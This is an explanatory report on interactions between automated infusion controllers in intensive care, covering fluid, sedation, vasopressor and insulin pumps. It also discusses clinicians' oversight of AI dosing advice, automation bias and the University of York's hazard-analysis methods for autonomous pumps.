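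Staff can avoid much of the interference in the line by giving noradrenaline its own line or, if that is impossible, by using tubing with a small dead volume. Separate lines do not prevent interference inside the body.

### Fluid and sedation in a circle

In the running example, a nurse sets the propofol and fluid rates. Suppose the hospital replaces both pumps with closed-loop controllers. The fluid controller aims for a target blood pressure, and the propofol controller aims for a target bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. Lower values mean deeper sedation, and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

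Yin, Tivay and colleagues, in *Conflicting Interactions in Multiple Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Treatments*, describe how the two controllers can drive each other:

1. The pressure is low, so the fluid controller gives fluid.
2. The fluid increases the volume of the blood and dilutes the propofol in it. Sedation becomes lighter and the index rises.
3. The sedation controller gives more propofol.
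4. Propofol relaxes the arteries, which lowers the resistance to blood flow. It also relaxes the veins, so they hold more blood and less returns to the heart. The pressure falls.
5. The fluid controller gives more fluid.

Each controller responds correctly to its own measurement. The pressure is below its set point at steps 1 and 5, so giving fluid is reasonable. The index is above its set point at step 3, and propofol lowers it. A manufacturer who tested either controller alone would see it reach its target. The problem is the total amount of fluid and propofol the patient receives, which neither controller targets.

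A simplified calculation gives the conditions under which the circle settles. Let F be the extra fluid and D the extra propofol, and suppose that

change in pressure = aF − bD

change in index = cF − dD

where a, b, c and d are positive constants. A doctor wants to raise the pressure by P and leave the index where it is. The index stays constant only if D = (c/d)F. Putting this into the pressure equation gives

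F = (P/a) × 1/(1 − r), where r = bc/(ad)

P/a is the fluid the patient would need if the propofol rate never changed. Each unit of fluid also raises the index, so the sedation controller gives more propofol, which lowers the pressure; r is the fraction of a unit of fluid needed to make up for that drop. Suppose one unit of fluid raises the pressure by 10 mmHg and the index by 4 points, while one unit of propofol lowers the index by 10 points and the pressure by 5 mmHg. Then r is 0.2, and the patient needs 25% more fluid than without the sedation controller. If a unit of fluid raised the pressure by only 2.5 mmHg, r would be 0.8 and the patient would need five times as much fluid as without the sedation controller. At r = 1 or above, no amount of fluid is enough, and the two controllers keep increasing their doses until something stops them.

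The body responds nonlinearly and over time. To study this circular interaction more realistically, Yin and colleagues modeled the circulation and how propofol moves through the body.

### Targets that a patient can reach together

The circulation part of the model was fitted to data from 28 sheep that had lost 25 mL of blood per kilogram and then received fluid. Propofol's effect on the circulation came from published measurements in 17 adults at three infusion rates. The model combines the two as percentage changes, on the assumption that propofol affects the circulation of sheep and people by similar percentages. Its errors on the data used to fit it were under 12% for the sheep and under 5% for the adults.

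The team then compared the model with experiments it had not used for fitting, four on bleeding and fluid and one on propofol. The model reproduced the direction of the changes and, roughly, their size. But these experiments tested fluid and propofol separately, so the model's account of the interaction between them, the study's subject, rests on the physiology written into the equations. Earlier animal experiments give some independent support for the dilution step, because they found that losing blood makes propofol act more strongly.

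The researchers used this model to map which pairs of targets a patient could reach together. In their main example, the patient has lost 0.75 L of blood, the fluid controller may give at most 1.5 L, and the propofol pump has a maximum rate. These limits put some combinations of pressure and index out of reach. If a doctor chose one of those combinations, one of the controllers hit its limit and missed its target. When the researchers removed the limits, the controllers did reach such targets, but with massive doses that pushed blood flow and vascular resistance to unacceptable levels.

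A target pressure and a target index can therefore each be reasonable for a patient but impossible to reach together. Neither controller can detect this from its own measurements. The sedation controller might hold its index on target while the fluid controller runs at its maximum and the pressure stays low. Staff could mistake this for a fault in the fluid pump or further bleeding.

The reachable region was much smaller with crystalloids, which are salt solutions that soon leak out of the blood vessels, than with colloids, which contain large molecules that stay in the blood longer. In the model, crystalloid had almost no lasting effect on pressure but still diluted the propofol. In the simplified equations, this corresponds to a small a and therefore a large r. Crystalloids are the usual first choice for sepsis, so a doctor who wants deeper sedation for the patient with sepsis may have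 to accept a lower pressure or raise it by another method.

Noradrenaline is one such method. A University of Maryland thesis, *De-conflicting management of fluid resuscitation and intravenous medication infusion* (2024), added a vasopressor to the model and found that the third treatment gave the designer more flexibility. That benefit depends on coordinating the controllers. If a noradrenaline controller aims for 85 mmHg and a separate fluid controller aims for 90, the pressure cannot settle at both. While the pressure is between the two targets, the fluid controller keeps adding fluid and the noradrenaline controller keeps cutting its drug, until the noradrenaline reaches zero or the fluid reaches its limit. The same could happen to two controllers with the same set point if their pressure sensors disagreed by a few mmHg.

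### Telling one controller what the other is about to do

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the controllers did better when they shared information. In one simulation, they deepened sedation by lowering the index from 70 to 40 while the pressure target stayed at 80 mmHg. Without notice of the change, the fluid controller reacted only after the pressure had started to fall, and the pressure strayed by up to 11 mmHg. With notice, the controller gave extra fluid in advance, and the pressure strayed by no more than 2 mmHg. They also tested the reverse effect by raising the pressure from 77 to 86 mmHg with a rapid dose of fluid. The index moved by up to 7 points without notice and by 1.5 with it. These disturbances lasted 25 to 30 minutes.

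The improvement in blood pressure is large enough to be useful, but it is probably a best case. The researchers calculated the extra fluid from the same model that played the part of the patient, so the correction was almost bound to be the right size. They also simulated one average patient. A real patient might need half as much fluid as the model predicts, or twice as much, and an early correction of the wrong size can itself disturb the pressure. (The group has since designed controllers meant to keep such conflicts within safe limits, in work such as Yin, Tivay and colleagues, in *Hemodynamic Safety Assurance in Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care*.)

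### When one controller is faster than the other

*Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices* (Jafari Ozoumchelooei, 2026) covers differences between patients. For this paper, a team from the University of Maryland and the US Food and Drug Administration simulated fluid and propofol controllers in a range of virtual patients, which are mathematical models of patients' responses. The controllers' targets were a pressure of 85 mmHg and an index of 60.

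In 86% of cases, the patient could remain at both targets without breaking the limits on cardiac output (the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute) and vascular resistance. That did not guarantee the patient could reach the targets safely, so the team tested all four combinations of fast and slow versions of the two controllers. A case failed if blood pressure dropped too low, sedation became too light, or cardiac output or vascular resistance went outside its limit along the way.

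| Fluid controller | Sedation controller | Pressure too low | Sedation too light | Cardiac output outside limit | Resistance outside limit | All limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2% | 0% | 16% | 13% | 82% |
| Fast | Slow | 0% | 23% | 23% | 21% | 60% |
| Slow | Fast | 59% | 0% | 18% | 14% | 34% |
| Slow | Slow | 19% | 0% | 19% | 14% | 66% |

A sedation controller and a fluid controller can interfere with each other if they respond at different speeds. If the sedation controller is faster, the propofol relaxes the blood vessels before the fluid controller has filled them, and blood pressure drops. If the fluid controller is faster, the fluid dilutes the propofol before the sedation controller replaces it, and the patient becomes too lightly sedated.

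Jafari Ozoumchelooei concludes that controllers of matched speed perform better, but the figures only partly support this. Both matched pairs beat both mismatched ones, though the worse matched pair succeeded 66% of the time and the better mismatched pair 60%. The presentation does not give the number of virtual patients, and with a hundred, that gap could be chance. The speed of the fluid controller matters a good deal in its own right. With a fast sedation controller, switching from a slow to a fast fluid controller raised the success rate from 34% to 82%.

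It is also doubtful that the two slow controllers were matched. With both in use, the pressure fell too low in 19% of cases and sedation never became too light. The same pattern appeared when sedation was fast and fluid was slow, so the "slow" sedation controller may still have been acting ahead of the "slow" fluid controller. That would fit the idea that mismatch does harm, but it would also mean that a hospital can learn little from the labels "fast" and "slow" about whether two products suit each other.

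The choice between pairs also depends on how one weighs the failures, which the success rate counts equally. A doctor who feared low blood pressure more than light sedation might prefer fast fluid with slow sedation, where the pressure never fell too low, even though the slow pair had a higher overall success rate. That would be an understandable choice for the patient with sepsis, whose organs already have a poor blood supply.

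When the two controllers ran together, median fluid use was also at least 20% higher than with the fluid controller alone, and median propofol use was at least 75% higher than with the sedation controller alone. Use rose because each treatment increased the need for the other. The extra doses carry risks even when both controllers meet their targets.

All these results come from simulation, and nobody has validated them in patients. The team designed its controllers to study safety and did not tune them for clinical use, so the percentages do not predict how often commercial devices would fail. The work does show that, in a model based on accepted physiology, two controllers that each work in isolation can break safety limits when used together.

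### Independent controllers in real patients

Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) report more favourable results from a clinical trial in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*. They randomly assigned 90 surgical patients aged 60 or over to manual care or to three independent controllers, one giving propofol and a painkiller, one giving fluid and one running the ventilator. Patients in the automated group spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and had a lower fluid balance. The lower fluid balance is not what one would expect if fluid and propofol had been driving each other upwards.

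Several features of the trial may explain this. The fluid controller was designed to optimise stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, so a fall in pressure after a dose of propofol did not by itself trigger more fluid. The anaesthetist chose the vasoconstrictor and its dose by hand. The propofol controller had upper and lower limits, and an investigator looked after every patient under automated control and could override the machines. The trial also excluded the most severely ill patients.

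The trial compared the whole arrangement with manual care, so it shows that the arrangement did well on these measures but not whether the controllers interfered with one another. It is still good evidence that independent controllers can work side by side when their targets conflict less and an expert is watching. A harder test would be a patient whose circulation is failing, watched by an intensive care nurse who has other tasks.

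### What changes the insulin dose

Fluids can also disturb the control of blood sugar and calcium. In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues ran five automatic control systems at once in three healthy, anaesthetised pigs for 72 hours each. The blood sugar controller infused a glucose solution and gave no insulin. When the fluid controller cut its rate sharply, blood sugar rose because there was less fluid to dilute the glucose. When the fluid rate went up, calcium in the blood fell, and the calcium controller reacted late because it relied on blood tests every two hours.

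Despite this, 98% of glucose readings stayed within the normal range, but only 73% of calcium readings did. The pigs had no infection, their anaesthetic dose was fixed and they received no vasopressor. Klingert and colleagues concluded that such controllers need to exchange information.

The insulin pump beside the patient with sepsis can also misread glucose, because it takes its measurements in a central vein where other infusions may be entering. Pharmacists often dilute noradrenaline in 5% glucose solution, which contains about 250 mmol/L of glucose. If just 2% of a sample came from that infusion, the reading would be about 5 mmol/L too high. A patient at 6 mmol/L, below the target range of 7.8 to 10.0, would appear to be above it at 11, and the pump would increase the insulin when it should reduce it.

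Even with perfect readings, other treatments keep changing the dose the patient needs. A tube feed supplies sugar at a steady rate, and the pump adjusts its insulin rate to balance it. Suppose the patient needs 5 units an hour, 3 of them to cover the feed. When a nurse stops the feed for a scan, the need soon falls towards 2 units, and until the pump responds, the patient receives up to two and a half times the insulin they need. The pump can stop the insulin but cannot raise blood sugar, so someone has to give glucose.

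Steroids, which doctors sometimes give in severe sepsis, have the opposite effect and act more slowly. They make the liver release more sugar and the tissues respond less to insulin, so the patient needs more insulin over the following hours. The need falls again after the steroid stops. Noradrenaline can also raise blood sugar, by making the liver release more sugar and by opposing insulin. An increase in propofol can therefore affect the insulin pump indirectly. Blood pressure falls, the noradrenaline controller raises its dose, and some time later blood sugar rises.

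Recovery reverses these effects, sometimes all at once. A patient may need far less insulin than the night before if, by morning, the infection is improving, the noradrenaline dose is falling, a doctor has stopped the steroid and the feed is off for a scan.

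## How clinicians work around and rely on automated pumps

When a nurse stops a patient's feed or a doctor starts a steroid, the insulin pump has no information about it until someone updates the record or the patient's glucose starts to change. The pump's safety therefore depends on how staff actually order, give and record treatment. Safety researchers call this work-as-done, as opposed to work-as-imagined, which is the work as procedures describe it.

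### Orders that come after the drug

Under the procedures, a doctor writes a full prescription and two nurses check it against the drug and the patient before the infusion starts. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) examines how practice differed from this in a 20-bed intensive care unit at an English teaching hospital. Between September 2018 and May 2019, the unit's clinicians met about monthly with specialists in safety, IT and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and each other). The group divided infusion work into 38 functions, such as ordering a drug or checking a line, and asked how and why each one varied.

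Doctors on this unit sometimes give an order aloud and write it down later, because the patient needs the drug immediately or the doctor is busy with a procedure such as inserting a central line. If the drug is high-risk, two nurses should hear the order. When an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, a nurse may continue it without an order and get the prescription afterwards. Written orders can also be incomplete, or contain little more than the word "fluids". The nurse then has to judge whether the missing detail matters enough to go and find the doctor.

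The clinicians described their own unit, and the team excluded ordinary mistakes from the analysis. The study therefore explains why staff depart from procedure, but not how often they do or how often it causes harm.

The insulin pump in the running example cannot start without a prescription to scan. Suppose the patient's glucose reaches 22 mmol/L while the doctor is inserting a line, and the doctor tells the nurse to start insulin. The nurse could have an ordinary pump running within minutes, but the autonomous pump will not start until the doctor has finished, taken off the gloves and logged in. A half-hour delay may not matter much for insulin, but if the noradrenaline pump had the same rule, a delay of a few minutes could kill a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing.

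The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* suggests a compromise. The pump prompts for an electronic order, the nurse can override the prompt by hand, and the system reminds the doctor to complete the order. This avoids the delay, but the pump may then act on an order that nobody has confirmed. If the doctor was talking about the patient in the next bed, the pump will adjust insulin for the wrong patient, and the mistake will not show in the record until the doctor responds to a reminder. Requiring a second nurse's badge for the override, to substitute for the second nurse who should hear the order, could reduce this risk.

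*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that shows why neither rule is always safe. A patient was receiving remifentanil, a strong opioid, although a doctor had cancelled the prescription. Staff had since decided to sedate the patient again, but nobody had written a new order. A pump that followed the record would have wrongly stopped the drug. If staff had not made that later decision, the record would have been the same, but stopping the drug would have been correct.

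### Too few ways into the vein

Patients on the unit that Furniss and colleagues studied can have 10 to 20 infusions at once, and some drugs cannot go through the same line. When there are not enough access points, nurses give drugs in a "pecking order". They may run one infusion faster than normal to make room for the next, or use a site in poor condition because delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

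Suppose a nurse pauses the insulin for 40 minutes to give an antibiotic through the same line. The nurse expects the resulting rise in glucose and would restart the insulin at about the old rate. If the designers didn't allow for pauses, the pump's program may treat the rise as a sign that the patient has become less responsive to insulin and restart at a higher rate.

Double checks vary for similar reasons. A nurse has to leave their own patient to check a colleague's infusion, so staff sometimes check quickly, check after the drug has started, or skip the check. A barcode check has the advantage of taking place every time, but Furniss and colleagues point out that when two nurses check a drug together, they also discuss the patient and notice how the other is coping.

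### Errors that pumps remove

Lyons and colleagues had observers at 16 NHS hospital trusts check 2,008 infusions against the prescription and local policy between April 2015 and December 2016. The observers found errors in 11.5% of infusions and discrepancies (minor or deliberate departures) in 53%. The error rate was lower in critical care, at 7.0%. Only 23 errors (1.1% of infusions) were potentially harmful, and none seemed likely to prolong a hospital stay.

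Some departures helped patients, such as giving fluids when no doctor was available to prescribe them, but others did not. In one case, a doctor prescribed an antibiotic to be given over three hours because the patient's kidneys were weak. The nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave it over the usual three to five minutes.

The study offers some evidence that pumps prevent errors. Infusions run by gravity, without a pump, had an error rate of 21.5%, compared with about 10% to 11% for those on a pump. Gravity infusions made up 8% of the total but accounted for eight of the 12 most serious rate errors. However, staff choose which infusions to run without a pump, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

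Smart pumps did no better than other pumps (10.3% against 10.8%). For a third of the infusions on smart pumps, the pump's library of drugs and dose limits had no suitable entry, so the pump could not check the dose. The observers also counted only errors still present when they arrived, so they would have missed any that a pump had already prompted staff to fix. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, a review of infusion-rate errors, describes a 2006 study by Wetterneck and others in which about three alerts a day led staff to reprogram a dose. The same hospital recorded 18 problems after the new pumps arrived.

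Wrong rates and missing orders were the most common errors in giving drugs, so an insulin pump that reads the prescription and sets its own rate could prevent more errors than a smart pump can. But most of the errors it prevented would have been harmless, so even a few serious new ones could outweigh the benefit.

### What patients, staff, developers and regulators expected

Between May and November 2019, Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 people about the insulin pump for the York-funded SAM project: four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. People in every group thought such a pump could reduce errors.

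Participants differed over how the automated pump would affect bedside care. All four patients valued the company of nurses, and one expected to feel "lost" with only machines, however well they worked. Several participants expected the pump to free up staff time. An intensive care nurse doubted this because nurses check pumps while they examine the patient, and estimated the saving at a few seconds per adjustment. The nurse added that some of what matters about a patient "can't be quantified".

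Some developers worried that people would not trust AI because they did not understand it. A member of the hospital's education staff worried instead that colleagues would trust the pump too much and stop questioning it. Both could be right, since staff might distrust the pump in the first weeks and become complacent after a year without incident.

Developers and regulators largely agreed that existing device standards were a good starting point. One developer wanted regulators to be more willing to accept a system that keeps changing after approval. The regulators accepted that approval would have to become more iterative, but expected developers to prove their competence and control versions strictly.

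Several participants thought the pump's logs would make incidents easier to investigate. Clinicians were more worried about who would be blamed. A nurse imagined a patient dying because noradrenaline had stopped, and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" One developer also thought that clinicians would be held responsible by default.

Nobody in the study had used such a pump, and all the patients and staff came from one hospital. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what people would want from the pump than of how they would behave when using it.

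### From adjusting the dose to watching it

The nurse's remark about checking pumps while examining the patient concerns situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Suppose that overnight the insulin pump raises its rate from 2 to 6 units an hour and holds glucose steady at 9 mmol/L. A nurse who had made those increases by hand would probably have wondered why the patient needed three times as much insulin. The infection might be getting worse, or insulin might be leaking from the line. But the pump made the increases, and the glucose reading, the most prominent number on the screen, did not change all night. A nurse can therefore learn less about the patient from the glucose reading when the pump controls glucose well.

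An alert could warn staff about the rising dose, but intensive care already has too many alerts. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one professional can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, and staff who hear that many respond more slowly or less often. In an example from University of York guidance, a pump has 70% confidence that it should move the patient to a different insulin scale. It makes the change and shows an "uncertainty marker". If the pump reviewed the dose every five minutes and marked one decision in ten, it would produce about 14 markers in a 12-hour shift. Four such pumps would produce nearly 60, and a nurse could easily overlook an important one.

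It is also hard to decide when an alert should sound. One hospital staff member described a patient whose glucose was still 25 mmol/L and not falling after 15 minutes at the regime's top rate of four units of insulin an hour. The designers would have to decide whether the pump should go to six, eight or 12 units, and when it should report a problem. If it alerts after 15 minutes, many alerts will be false, because insulin takes time to work. If it first raises the rate to 12 units an hour, it may be pumping insulin into a line that has come loose.

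When the pump does ask for help, the nurse needs to be able to take over. Suppose it has run reliably for 18 months and then stops during a night shift, just after a doctor has given a steroid. A nurse who has not set an insulin rate since training must now choose one, for a patient whose needs are changing. Staff in the interviews said they had seen colleagues' skills decline after earlier systems arrived. Good measurements are lacking, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies raised loss of skill and none evaluated it systematically over time. (How the pump should hand over control is a separate design problem.)

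Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. In the previous section's example, a contaminated blood sample makes the pump read glucose as too high and increase the insulin. The nurse sees a high reading and a higher dose, which are consistent with each other. To find the error, the nurse would have to doubt the reading and take blood from somewhere else. York's guidance relies on training and on explanations from the system to help clinicians notice inappropriate doses. In this case, the explanation would be that glucose is high, which would make the wrong dose more convincing.

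### How often clinicians catch unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. The doctor then saw recommended doses, supposedly from an AI system, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give them automatically. This question makes the experiment relevant to autonomous pumps. Four of each doctor's six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme under- or overdoses.

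The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so about one in six would have reached the patient. Festor and colleagues also report 92%, which counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. That figure is generous, because doctors asked for a senior opinion 40% of the time before they had seen any recommendation. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

These rates would be hard to sustain on a ward. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and a pump that bad would never be approved. If one dose in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about 295 of every 1,000 doses, only eight of them unsafe. Staff would soon learn to intervene less often, and would then probably miss more of the unsafe doses.

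Other conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, had settled on their own dose before seeing the advice, and knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had initially stopped the recommendation gave in.

Every recommendation came with four explanations, including the measurements that had influenced it most and its predicted effect on mortality. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704). They did not look clearly more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Doctors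 rated the explanations as useful, but those who rated them highly did not look at them more. Because every recommendation had explanations, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped doctors to stop unsafe doses.

Subtler errors are harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' from 80% to 20%. Training does not solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who received correct suggestions.

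There is less evidence about nurses, who would do most of the supervising. Most participants in the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* were nurses. On average, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

### When imperfect advice helps

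Clinicians can also do better than the advice they receive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis. Five experts had rated every combination of fluids and vasopressors. The advice came from a real model that had seemed to outperform clinicians on past records overall, but not in complex cases.

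| What the physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When the advice was poor, they often changed one part of it, such as the vasopressor, and kept the rest. A few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. The improvement over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and physicians moved towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was poor as when it was good. Warnings also led some physicians to avoid good treatments that the model had wrongly listed as ones to avoid.

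A pump that acted on this model's recommendations alone would have chosen a top-rated treatment in 31.8% of these cases, less often than physicians did without advice. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the gap does not apply to routine patients, but it shows how much worse treatment choices can be when a system that works reasonably well as an adviser acts alone.

Physicians may also fail to learn from experience that a system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as highly or less sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, and the drug worked equally well in both groups. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though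 the correct rating for both was 50. Few of the physicians were intensive care specialists, and they had only the label and the outcome to judge by. But they saw the result of every decision immediately, which is more feedback than a nurse gets when the pump changes a dose.

### Whether the clinician can be the main protection

On one view, the clinician is the best protection against a faulty pump. Nurses and doctors make up for late orders and missing details, and can see things that no sensor measures. They also treat AI advice with caution. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a small group of intensive care doctors and nurses about the AI Clinician. A junior doctor on a night shift would follow its advice only if it agreed with their own view, and would otherwise want a colleague's opinion.

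The opposing view is that people are poor supervisors of machines that usually work. Sujan and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task to rely less on people, then expect people with less practice to step in at short notice when the automation fails. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States while its safety driver was using a phone. Some researchers object to blaming such accidents on over-reliance, because this draws attention away from the organisation that gave someone such a difficult job.

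The experiments fit both positions, because they mostly tested people who were making decisions. In Festor's study, doctors examined the patient and chose a dose before seeing the advice, and in Sivaraman's, physicians had to choose a treatment in every case. A nurse makes no decision when an insulin pump adjusts itself every few minutes, so a catch rate of 83% is probably too optimistic for such a pump. The nurse is still likely to notice that a patient looks worse, or to remember that the feed is off, but it would be unwise to count on them to spot a plausible but wrong insulin dose.

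Even that limited protection depends on the nurse being there. The unit Furniss and colleagues studied generally has one nurse per patient. A hospital that buys autonomous pumps to save nursing time and then gives each nurse two patients will weaken the supervision that made the pumps seem acceptable.

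## Setting the conditions of use and finding hazardous interactions

A hospital cannot rely on nurses to catch every plausible but wrong dose from an autonomous insulin pump, so the manufacturer has to work out in advance when the pump might give one. SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, offers a method. In its first two stages, developers define what the system may decide and under what conditions, then check which of its decisions could do harm.

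### What the pump may decide, and where

Hawkins and colleagues start with the system's autonomous capabilities, which are often only part of what it does. The insulin pump is allowed to increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion within its programmed limits, but not to change the glucose target, give glucose or restart a feed. The developers must also set out who does what where people and the system share responsibility. For example, because the pump cannot raise low glucose, it is safe only when a nurse is within reach to give sugar.

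The next step is the operational domain model, which explicitly describes the conditions under which the developers claim the system is safe. It covers the patients, drugs, devices and staff that the pump may encounter, including those not involved in its task. Propofol, for example, belongs in the model because it can affect blood sugar indirectly, through the noradrenaline dose.

The level of detail in the model is hard to get right. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose model lists "doors" but not their material, although some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins therefore advise developers to start with a rough model and add detail only when a safety analysis shows it is needed. Their analysis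 of a delivery robot identified three objects that sensors might miss: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. Laboratory tests then showed that no single sensor could detect all three in every kind of light.

A model for the insulin pump might develop in the same way:

| Element | First draft | Detail added later | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube feed | Present or absent | Running or stopped, and for how long | The patient needs less insulin once the feed stops |
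| Steroid | Given or not | Dose, and hours since the last one | The need for insulin rises and falls over hours |
| Noradrenaline | Running or not | Diluted in glucose or saline, and where it enters the vein | Glucose from the infusion can contaminate the pump's blood samples |
| Staff | Nurses and doctors | Whether someone nearby can give glucose | The pump cannot correct low glucose |

The weakness of this approach is that analysts may not be able to tell from a rough model where it needs more detail. An analyst who wrote "noradrenaline" without knowing that pharmacists often dilute it in glucose would have no reason to ask what it was diluted in, though a pharmacist or bedside nurse on the review team might think to ask.

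The developers then list operating scenarios, which are sequences of events rather than single moments. In one scenario, a ventilated patient is on insulin and a tube feed. A nurse stops the feed, the patient goes for a scan, and the nurse restarts the feed an hour later. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment, and suggest checking the list with experienced reviewers, simulations and records from systems already in use. For a new kind of pump, developers would have to use records of ordinary infusions, which leave out much of what staff do.

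### When the feed has stopped and the pump has no record of it

In the second stage, developers break each scenario into steps and mark the understanding points and decision points. At an understanding point, the system needs a fact about its surroundings, for example when it classifies a patient's vital signs. Developers phrase the need for this fact as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the feed running?" At a decision point, the system has to choose between options, such as whether or not to raise a dose. A learned policy may go straight from readings to a dose without a separate understanding step, which makes the distinction harder to apply.

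For each decision, the developers compare the real state of the environment with the system's "belief state" (the information it acts on). They then write down the outcome of each option. Suppose, as before, that the patient needs 5 units of insulin an hour with the feed running and 2 without it. A nurse has stopped the feed, but the pump's information still shows the feed as running, and glucose has not yet started to fall.

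| Real state | Pump's information | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed stopped | Feed running | Increase the rate | Hazardous: glucose falls quickly |
| Feed stopped | Feed running | Maintain 5 units an hour | Hazardous: the patient soon gets two and a half times the insulin they need |
| Feed stopped | Feed running | Decrease the rate | Safe if it soon reaches about 2 units an hour; otherwise still hazardous, but slower |
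| Feed stopped | Feed running | Stop the pump | Avoids adding to the excess insulin, but glucose later rises too high if the pump stays off |

The pump will probably maintain the rate, because nothing in its information calls for a change. The guidance describes a hazardous scenario in three parts, which here are:

- Situation: the pump is controlling the glucose of a tube-fed patient
- Environment state: the feed has stopped
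- Decision: the pump maintains the infusion rate

The three do not include the pump's missing information. Hawkins and colleagues leave out the belief state because it is only a possible cause of the failure. The patient would come to the same harm if the pump had the right information and its program responded wrongly. The remedies differ, however, because a data link from the feed pump would supply the missing information but would not correct a faulty program.

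In the guidance's insulin example, the environment state is blood sugar, which rises, and the pump registers the rise but keeps the insulin rate the same. An analysis based only on blood sugar would reveal the stopped feed only after blood sugar had begun to fall and the excess insulin was already in the blood. If the feed is a separate element, analysts can see the hazard while there is still time to prevent it.

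They also consider what could make the outcome worse. Sedation hides the symptoms of low glucose, and during a scan the nurse may be outside the room. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait without hurting anyone, but stopping insulin may harm a patient with diabetes and sepsis, who cannot go without it for long.

Yes-or-no questions can miss problems of timing. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards it identifies came from mistimed or premature actions and from people misreading the state of the system, with no component at fault. One of the paper's methods uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For a message that the feed has stopped, an analyst would ask what happens if the message never arrives, arrives when nobody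 has touched the feed, arrives before the nurse has finished stopping it, arrives late, or gives the wrong feed rate. If the pump kept to 5 units an hour until a message arrived 40 minutes late, the patient would get about 2 units too many.

### Too many combinations to list

The table above covers a single co-treatment. If the analysts included six (feed, steroid, noradrenaline, propofol, fluids and antibiotics) and gave each three states (steady, recently increased and recently reduced), there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations. With four possible pump decisions, the table would have 2,916 rows. At five minutes a row, one analyst would need 243 hours, or about six working weeks, to complete it.

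A manufacturer could do that, but the table does not yet include the pump's information. If the pump's record of each treatment can also be in any of the three states, there are 729 × 729 × 4 = 2,125,764 rows, which would take one person about 85 years. The table would still omit any treatment that nobody had thought of.

Studying only the hazardous rows in detail can save work. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, tried this on robots that deliver packages in a university building. Their decision analysis led to 32 safety requirements. For comparison, they carried out a full hazard and operability study, which applies guide words to every point in the robots' tasks. It ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots.

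This is encouraging, but the same team did both analyses, on one system in a building it could largely control. The shortcut also depends on marking the right rows as safe. An insulin dose that is safe for glucose may still be unsafe because insulin also lowers potassium in the blood, which can disturb the heart's rhythm.

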